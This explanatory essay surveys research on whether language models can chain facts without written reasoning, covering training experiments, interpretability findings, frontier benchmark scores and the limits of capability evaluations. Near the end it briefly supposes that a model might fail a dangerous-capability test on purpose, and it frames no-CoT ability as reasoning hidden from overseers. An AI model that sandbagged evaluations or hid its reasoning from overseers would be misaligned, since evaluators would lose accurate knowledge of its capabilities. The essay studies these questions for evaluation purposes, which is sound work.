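Fine-tuning adds facts to a model that has already learned most of what it knows. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues instead controlled all of a model's training. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They then trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of all these people.

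For half of the people, the exposed group, they could add text that combined two facts. The other half, the held-out group, appeared only in single-fact biographies, and their friends and enemies were also in the held-out group. After this pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on everyone else:

| Combined text about the exposed group | Two-hop accuracy, exposed | Two-hop accuracy, held out |
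|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database-style records | 76% | 1% |

The model trained without combined text had 97% accuracy on single facts, so it was not failing because it lacked the facts. Sentences that named the friend did not help on their own, probably because a model that has just read "Delia Crane" can predict "Ashford" from her biography without using Marcus Halloway.

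Much of the 76% may come from memory rather than reasoning. The fine-tuning data didn't include the test questions, but the pretraining text about these people included sentences, like the one about Marcus Halloway's friend, that state the answer to a two-hop question outright. In a separate breakdown, the same model could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. If that figure is comparable, the model gave right answers about many friends it couldn't name. The breakdown doesn't quite match the overall single-fact accuracy, so the exact share of such answers is uncertain. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% even for the exposed group. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

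Fine-tuning couldn't make up for the missing text. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised two-hop accuracy to only 8% for the exposed group and left the held-out group at 1%. Full fine-tuning brought the exposed group to 99%, but the model's accuracy on single facts about the held-out people fell to 1%, so the experiment could no longer test whether it had learned a general skill. Models up to six times as large did no better on the held-out group.

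Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can do silent multi-hop reasoning about a person only if it saw that person in combined contexts during pretraining. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the fictional fans of Scala had never appeared in such contexts either. But Scala is a real language that the model had presumably read about in many contexts, so perhaps what matters is how the model learned the second fact.

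### Why the second fact has to be in the right place

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give a reason to expect this. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all the individual facts, along with many of the two-hop facts that follow from 95% of them. The remaining 5% appeared only as individual facts and were not used to form any two-hop facts in the training data.

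After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99% of its training data, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. The researchers kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on new combinations from the large group was almost perfect. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the facts that had appeared only on their own stayed at 0%, even after 2 million steps.

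How quickly the model learned to combine facts depended on the ratio of combined facts to single facts in the training data, not on the amount of data. With 18 combined facts for each single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to see what had changed. In the fully trained model, the layers up to layer 5 find the bridge entity, and the layers above use it to find the answer. Since layers don't share weights, the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training pushes them to store one only if the fact appears as the second step of a combined fact. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this explanation. It measures how much information models can store and finds evidence that they have to learn each fact twice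 to answer two-hop questions without written reasoning, but not with it.

This could explain late resolution, since training may never have led the upper layers to store the name of Lennon's spouse. Adding more layers might not help if those layers don't contain the fact.

### An unused result or a missing ability

In the model that Wang and colleagues trained, the bridge entity could be clearly decoded at layer 5 long before the model could combine new facts. At that stage, changing the hidden state there had very little effect on the model's answers to training questions, which it answered correctly, apparently from memory. A researcher who saw only the decoded bridge entity and the right answer would have concluded that both hops had worked.

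*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* reports that the same disconnection causes wrong answers. When the second hop differed from those in the training data, the lower layers still produced the correct intermediate result, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn such results into outputs rather than use them to look up a second fact.

Finding John Lennon in a failed run is therefore compatible with two different situations:

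- The result goes unused, although the model has learned the second hop. Lennon may be too faint, or represented in a form that the later layers can't read. Supplying him in a usable form should produce "Yoko Ono" without any training.
- The ability to combine is missing. The layers after Lennon appears have never learned to find his spouse, so even a perfect representation of him there would not help. The model needs training, or some way to send Lennon back to layers that do have the fact.

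Back-patching can't distinguish these two possibilities, because it copies the representation of Lennon back to the lower layers in either case. A better test is to insert a clear representation of Lennon at the layer where one normally appears in successful runs.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) describes a similar test on models that had just learned a new fact. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan can name her country, but when asked for that country's head of state, it often names her old country's or answers "Japan". Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of such two-hop questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 54% for the same questions about its original facts.

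Shi recorded the model's hidden state for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it in place of the one for "the country she is a citizen of". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop therefore worked more often once it received the new country in the right form. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan", but the intermediate result that later layers used usually remained closer to the old country.

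A training method based on this finding makes the hidden state for the description resemble the one for the country's name, without using any two-hop questions. On the test with fictional people and real second facts, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. Much of the original failure in that test therefore came from how the model had stored the new fact rather than from an inability to chain facts.

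The fully invented couples are a harder case because the model had never read about Hay before fine-tuning and had no established way of representing her. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the model represents Hay differently as an answer to "Who is Russ married to?" than as the subject of "Where was Hay born?". *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge (2025)* supports this idea with a simple change to synthetic training data. When models are also trained to map each bridge entity to itself, they can combine facts that they have only seen separately.

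### How much training it takes

If the ability to combine facts is missing, training can create it, but the cost rises steeply with the number of hops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts about people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combine two, three or four of them. In the larger of their two datasets, with 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, the results were:

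| Hops | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 25% |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 6.3% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three hop counts and left large gaps between the amounts of data they tried, so the exact rate is uncertain, and two hops may need fewer than 20,000 questions. But the number of possible questions grows even faster, so the models did learn something general. In the four-hop case, they were trained on one in eight of the possible questions and answered all the rest correctly.

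The amount of training data needed depends mainly on the variety of relations, not the length of the chain. When the first two steps of every four-hop question always used the same relations, the model needed only 20,000 questions. Teaching shorter chains before longer ones also reduced the amount of data needed, though it still grew with chain length. Even the successful models needed more layers for longer chains, because they found the bridge entities one after another in deeper layers.

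Yu and colleagues tested whether training also helps a model that already knows a lot of real facts. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question about historical dates, the model wrote eight answers, and training favored the correct ones. The table shows how often the model then failed on questions that had passed the double-gate protocol:

| Training | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
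|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Questions with 2 or 4 facts | 25% | 60% | 74% |
| Questions with 2, 4 or 6 facts | 24% | 52% | 77% |
| The same, but longer and with more trainable weights | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| Questions with 2, 4, 6 or 8 facts, also longer | 8% | 21% | 36% |

Accuracy on single facts barely changed, so the model did not improve by learning more dates. The failure rate on eight-fact questions fell substantially only when the training included questions of that length. Training the model to imitate good answers worked much less well. The model still failed 64% of four-fact questions after fine-tuning on correct answers to the two- and four-fact questions, and 77% after fine-tuning on answers with reasoning.

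These gains may not reflect a better ability to combine facts. The training sets contain 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has at the trained lengths. If they are the same questions, the model may have memorized some of the answers, which would also explain why it improved so little on longer questions. Since the standard prompt allows some written reasoning, the model may also have learned to reason better in writing. The experiment shows that training can reduce these failures, but it is weak evidence about what a model can learn to do without writing out its reasoning.

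### From small models to large ones

The extreme failure rates in these experiments don't carry over to large models and familiar facts. Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% on two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, far above the 1% for invented people. One likely reason is that a real entity appears in many more contexts than an invented one. A large model may have read thousands of sentences that give Japan's capital, currency or prime minister, including many that refer to Japan only indirectly. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that happen to occur near each other in long documents could replace the combined sentences in their experiment.

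Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem for newly learned facts. GPT-4o failed on the invented couples, as the small models did. When Shi moved from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 14-billion-parameter one, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning rose only from 30% to 38%. A larger model still needs a second copy of each fact if its layers have separate weights.

This suggests that large models' ability to answer two-step questions varies with how often they have had to use a fact as the second step. That would fit the SOCRATES results, where the best models did far better on questions that went through a country than on those that went through a year. A model could then reliably name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" but fail on the same question about a little-known singer's song, even if it can name both the singer and the singer's spouse when asked directly.

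## How frontier models score without written reasoning, and what a failed test shows

Experiments on small models and invented facts can show what goes wrong, but not how often it happens in the models people use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured this with real facts, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60% on two-hop questions comes from his test. One of the questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall the atomic number, 37, add it to 1900 and recall who won in 1937. Its reply must contain only the answer.

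Greenblatt built the questions from templates. Each starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to identify something else, such as the element with that atomic number or the state that joined the union in that position. Longer questions add more steps, such as naming that state's flower.

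This design limits guessing, because every template has many possible answers, and a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. The design also limits memorization, since few texts are likely to have linked rubidium to the 1937 literature prize. Greenblatt avoided steps in which the description is practically a name for the answer, as "the 17th US president" is for Andrew Johnson. He relied on the facts being unrelated, whereas Yang and colleagues searched billions of documents to build SOCRATES. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the whole questions when it could reason in writing, so the questions are fair.

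| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. Newer models were not always better. For example, Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

The Gemini scores are a little less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn the model's reasoning off. To prevent reasoning, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer, limited replies to 20 tokens and counted a reply as wrong if it included any reasoning. The model might still have reasoned without showing it, and he put the chance that this greatly inflated its scores at a bit less than 10%. Its failure on four-hop questions makes this less likely, since it would have solved many of them with written reasoning.

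Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a subset of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because the model is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the subset left out.

### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023, machine-learning researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned the prediction into two questions on the prediction market Manifold about what models would be able to do by 2026. In the easier one, a model must add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. In the harder one, it must name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

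Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro answered the harder question correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% of the time without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong about both questions. The conclusion about the harder question rests on one model, prompted with 20 worked examples that the market's terms may not have allowed.

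Greenblatt also wrote larger sets of similar questions, which are more informative than any single one:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose atomic number is such a sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

A model can recall two numbers at the same time and add them. To name the element that corresponds to the sum, it must compute the sum before it can recall the name, and accuracy falls by 53 points in one model and 78 in the other. The two sets of questions use slightly different facts, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. The difficulty seems to lie in using one fact to recall another, as it did in the training experiments.

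### The same weights, a different score

Greenblatt's scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include filler, in this case a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, both models did much worse:

| | Two hops, without → with filler | Three hops, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

The count gives the model more room to compute but no hint about the answer, like the dots at which Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate results. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on the sums of two recalled numbers when given the bare question once and 84.7% when given it five times.

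Not every model benefits. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems with and without a count from 1 to 100. One task chained five to seven operations, and the other was the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. A selection of their results:

| | Chained arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
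|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The study's largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on chained arithmetic. That figure is doubtful because the experimenters could not insert the filler into this model's reply themselves, and the model's results may reflect which replies they were able to count.

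Filler can change which of two models scores higher. On chained arithmetic, Sonnet 4.5 scores slightly below DeepSeek V3.2 without filler and clearly above it with filler. Baherwani and colleagues advise against ranking models by these numbers because they could not control how each company ran its model.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of each year's physics laureate, so that it could look facts up instead of recalling them. When he repeated the problem and the tables as well, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When it had to recall the facts, it scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions. Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a chain of four steps without written reasoning, but it mostly fails to follow even a two-step chain when it has to recall the facts from its weights.

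A low score describes a model's performance under a particular test condition. Gemini 3 Pro gets 18% of three-hop questions right when the prompt has no filler and 34% when it does. Neither number is a measure of the model's three-hop reasoning ability in general, and a prompt that nobody has tried might produce a different score.

### Three minutes of human work

Two-hop questions are a narrow test. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) reports a broader study by a large team from Redwood Research and other groups. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include math, coding, puzzles and factual knowledge. The models had to answer without first writing out a chain of thought (CoT).

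The result is a time horizon, the length of task that a model gets right half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The team calculated it in three steps:

1. They estimated how long a person with pencil, paper and a calculator needs for each question. Some times came from existing data or small trials. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.
2. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of a right answer to the human time t, of the form P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b)). Since longer tasks are harder, a is negative.
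3. They read off the time at which P is one half, which is t = e^(−b/a).

GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, measured by how long a person would take, not by how long the model thinks. The person is allowed to write things down, but the model is not.

Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days. The 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days, which corresponds to annual growth by a factor of anywhere from about 1.44 to 4.5. The interval is wide partly because the result depends on which benchmarks are included, and the team repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different random selections of them.

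As a check, the team also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. The rough agreement between the two measures suggests that the trend does not depend on the estimates of human time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found a much faster doubling, every 182 days, for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say has produced most of the progress since GPT-4.

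### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a longer time horizon without written reasoning than the earlier trend predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up on 37 of the same benchmarks, puts that horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, with a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. The median forecast from the earlier data was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

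The new estimate is much less certain than the old one. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has too few long tasks to show where Astra begins to fail. The usual calculation gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that has no upper bound. The underlying curve is so flat that the task length at which Astra would be right 80% of the time is only one minute.

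To get a usable estimate, the experimenters added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimated horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. When they varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of the tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

A commenter on the same post objected that nothing in the data supports assuming a score of zero on two-hour tasks, and that Astra might well get half of them right. The commenter would say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. That is the safer reading, because the upper end of the published range comes mostly from that assumption.

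A separate measurement supports this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on competition math alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

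Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, at first suspected the same and therefore wrote new questions. There are only 24 of them, and Subramani calls the study unsystematic, but one group of four is especially instructive. The shortest starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces a name with a description that leads to it:

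| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through the birth city of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Each question was run 20 or 50 times, and the service reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle at most roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two to three. Gao's harder question had prompted the experiment, and the market on that question was still at 68% at the time.

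The jump may come from a change in design. Sebastian Raschka discusses reports, which he treats as rumors, that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Such a model could return to the layers that hold a fact after identifying which fact it needs. Back-patching does this manually, and Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou trained a link for the same purpose. Subramani finds the idea plausible but has no direct evidence for it.

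A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* lists horizons for the benchmarks that still gave a usable estimate for Astra, and they range from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging from an AI agent's actions whether it was misbehaving. On a benchmark with up to ten chained lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%. Yet Astra usually fails the Einstein question, which a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

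Filler changes Astra's scores too. Adding a count to 500 raised its score on competition math from 77% to about 89%, but adding a count to 10 lowered its score on a benchmark of strategic reasoning with numerical answers by 14 points. Nobody could have chosen a single prompt in advance that would produce its best performance on both.

### What the parts predict about the whole

If a model recalls each of two facts correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get about 90% of two-hop questions right (0.95 × 0.95). Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in Greenblatt's test, got 60%.

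The model would know both facts for 90% of questions if its errors on them never overlapped, and for 95% if they overlapped as much as possible. The prediction's assumption that these errors are independent therefore can't explain a score of 60%. In this example, the model fails on about a third of the questions for which it knows both facts, and those failures come from combining the facts.

Opus 4.5 scored 99.7% on single steps, which predicts about 99% on two-hop questions. With written reasoning it came close to that, scoring 96.8% on the whole test. Without it, the model scored below 31% on two-hop questions.

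*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an even wider gap in models of up to 8 billion parameters trained for its experiments. Every model gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99.1% of the time when asked for it directly. When the question required a second step, most did barely better than random guessing. Only the largest reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the question came with 500 tokens of background text.

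The same thing can happen at the end of a longer chain. Astra got the Ulm question right 62% of the time. It can surely name Einstein's birthplace, so it should have scored near 62% on the version with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" as well, but it scored 20%. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, but even 42% is well below the prediction.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls further at four hops than a constant loss per link would predict. If each link between two facts held 60% of the time, the model would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the measured 34%. It would also answer 22% of four-hop questions correctly, but it scored near chance on them. The comparison is rough because the longer questions use different combinations of facts, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from two and three hops to four.

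Tests of the separate parts of a question therefore overestimate how well a model will do when it has to answer the whole question immediately. But almost every model in ordinary use can write out its reasoning, and tests of the whole question without written reasoning underestimate what such a model can do. A score like the 96.8% is a better guide to whether Opus 4.5 could help with a task that chains several facts. The low score is useful for estimating how much the model could work out without writing any reasoning for an overseer to read.

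If an evaluator tests only the parts of a dangerous task and finds that a model can do all of them, the evaluator has good reason to expect that the model can do the whole task with written reasoning. If the model fails completely at the whole task without written reasoning, that is no reason to expect it to fail when it can write out its steps.

### Can a failed test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that no test of behavior can show that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators who see a model complete a task know that it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting might let the model succeed.

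The main example comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, software that provides tools and organizes the model's work. The model then exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. The final score was 20 times the first, so the original 5% was not the limit of what the model could do.

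Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model with only some of the skills a task requires might learn a missing one from material in its prompt. Greenblatt's experiment with tables is a harmless example. Opus 4.5 failed most two-hop questions from memory but solved nearly all of them when the facts were in its prompt.

The example shows that a test can greatly underestimate what a model can do, though not that every test does. The models Greenblatt tested stayed near chance on four-hop questions even when he tried filler and repetition, which is stronger evidence that they lack the ability than failure on a single plain prompt would be. But the strength of such evidence depends on how many of the useful methods the evaluators tried, and they can't know how many are still undiscovered.

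Behavioral tests can't establish a firm upper limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah calculated a bound from Gemma 3's architecture that holds for any prompt, but it is far too high to rule out much that evaluators care about.

The best reply to the argument is that evaluators often don't need to find the limit of what a model could do. The risk of misuse depends on what people can get it to do. If skilled evaluators with more time and better access than any attacker can't get the model to help with an attack, an attacker probably can't either, even if the model has the underlying ability.

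Barnett and Thiergart accept this, but add that the evaluators must actually be better than the attackers. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by training it for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do the same. A well-funded state might be better at it anyway.

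The cybersecurity example is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the reply, because the better scaffolding arrived after the first evaluation ended. Evaluators test a model for a limited period, while attackers can keep trying for as long as it is available and use any method published since. A failed test therefore supports a claim about misuse within a certain period by people with certain skills. That claim is useful, and evaluators can renew it by testing again.

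The reply does not help with a model that acts on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no evaluator brought out. It might also fail the test on purpose, but showing that would require separate evidence.

Developers have partly adopted this view. In the Astra system card, OpenAI states that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that further prompting or training could reveal more. The score on one of its biology tests depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63.33% of 60 questions about laboratory work correctly, below the experts' 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. But it had declined to answer many of them, as it was trained to do for safety. When OpenAI counted these refusals as right answers, the score rose to 90%.

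OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it bounds only the effect of refusals. The model might also have done better on the questions it tried and got wrong.

### How papers report their tests

Readers can account for test conditions only if they know them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined whether academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 report these conditions. Among 112,303 records that mention language models, they identified 18,574 that evaluate one.

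Among papers on models that can reason in writing, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether the reasoning was on. Opus 4.5 gets nearly all of Greenblatt's questions right with reasoning on and most of them wrong with it off. Only 18.4% of full texts give the date of the test, which readers need because companies often replace and update their models.

The tested models were usually not the best available either. Gringras and Salahshoor compared them with the strongest public model at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They had to estimate the test date for many papers. In the 746 papers that state the date and have a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may be partly due to the estimates.

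Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper might test GPT-4o mini with one plain prompt, no reasoning and no tools, and conclude that language models fail at medical diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a better model or prompt. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for authors to describe the model and how they tested it.

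### What a report of a failed test should state

For multi-step questions, four pieces of information matter most. The table shows them for Gemini 3 Pro's result on three-hop questions:

| What to state | Gemini 3 Pro, three hops |
|---|---|
| Whether the model could reason in writing, and how the testers made sure | No. They began the answer for it and counted any reply with reasoning as wrong |
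| Scores on the separate parts | 99.7% for Opus 4.5, which served to check the questions |
| How hard the testers tried to get a better result | 20 worked examples; 18% without filler and 34% with a count to 300 |
| What the hidden states contained | Unknown, because Google does not publish the weights |

The first item needs its second half because companies do not always let testers switch reasoning off or see all of it. Without scores on the individual facts, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked a fact or failed to combine the facts it knew. Those scores should come from the same model, and the Gemini result is weak on this point. The report should also count separately the cases where a model declined to answer, as OpenAI did.

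Elicitation effort is the hardest item to describe because it has no common unit. It helps to report the score at more than one level of effort, as Greenblatt did. A score that stops rising as testers add examples, filler and attempts is better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than one that is still rising. If testers stopped because of cost, the report can say so. UK AISI states its time horizons for cyberattack tasks "given a 2.5M token limit", so readers know that a higher token limit might give a longer horizon.

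Internal evidence can show where a failed run went wrong, but it does not show that the failure will be easy to fix. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum of two atomic numbers, both numbers could often be read from its internal state, yet adding filler tokens barely raised its accuracy on such sums. Testers who find the intermediate results should therefore also report what happened when they tried to make the model use them.

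## Whether behaviour gives a lower bound on what a model knows

Evaluators may infer that a model knows the answer if it completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", and that it doesn't know if it writes "Linda McCartney". People who call behaviour a lower bound on knowledge accept only the first inference. They think a model knows everything it gets right, and possibly more.

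Models sometimes compute the correct intermediate result and still answer wrongly, which is a good reason not to infer from a wrong answer that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Inferring knowledge from a correct answer is also unreliable, because a model can use a shortcut to answer correctly without knowing the facts that the question seems to require.

### What a wrong answer shows

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall, or just that they have poor motor control. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies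 stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They apparently do expect objects to fall, even though their everyday behaviour doesn't show it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three factors that can hide a language model's competence in a similar way:

- The test may demand an extra skill. A model may do badly when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, even though it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
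- The model may have too little computation available, for example because it has to answer at once.
- Another process inside the model may interfere, such as memorized answers that get in the way of a general method.

The model may get the Lennon question wrong because it has too few layers left after it identifies Lennon, or because his name outscores his spouse's.

Sums of atomic numbers show most clearly why it is unsafe to infer from a wrong answer that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek V3 got some of these sums wrong, including the one for tungsten and carbon, but in most such failures Brauer and colleagues could read both atomic numbers from its hidden states. The wrong answers showed that the model couldn't reliably add two recalled numbers under those conditions, but they were poor evidence about whether it knew the numbers.

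The same problem arises with single facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model usually gives the right answer to at least one of two prompts that begin with the original Wikipedia passage, cut off before the answer. It counts the fact as known if the model usually answers each of four ordinary questions correctly. Two of these questions reverse the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

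GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Another prompt could therefore bring out at least four in five of the facts they failed to recall. This standard for recall is strict, because a model must answer all four questions about a fact correctly. Still, an evaluator who asked only a question that the model failed would have wrongly concluded that the fact was missing. When the models could reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall without reasoning.

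Training can also make such facts easier to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning turned rare right answers into reliable ones without adding new knowledge. This works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally, because the training reinforces the model's own right answers.

Failure is still evidence, and it becomes stronger as evaluators rule out other explanations. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught American Sign Language, since chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. If a model can't name the performer of "Imagine" however the question is worded, even with a relevant passage in the prompt and time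 to reason, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't know.

### What a right answer shows

A model may answer "Yoko Ono" because it has memorized a direct link between her and "Imagine", so the right answer doesn't show that the model knows who performed the song. This probably happened in Karmim and colleagues' tests with invented people, where one model seems to have answered two-hop questions about many friends it couldn't name.

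Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain why some successes are poor evidence of an ability. They imagine a man who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorized which vases are genuine, or if he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the most worn, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. A model can also succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the right answer is no evidence that the model can add.

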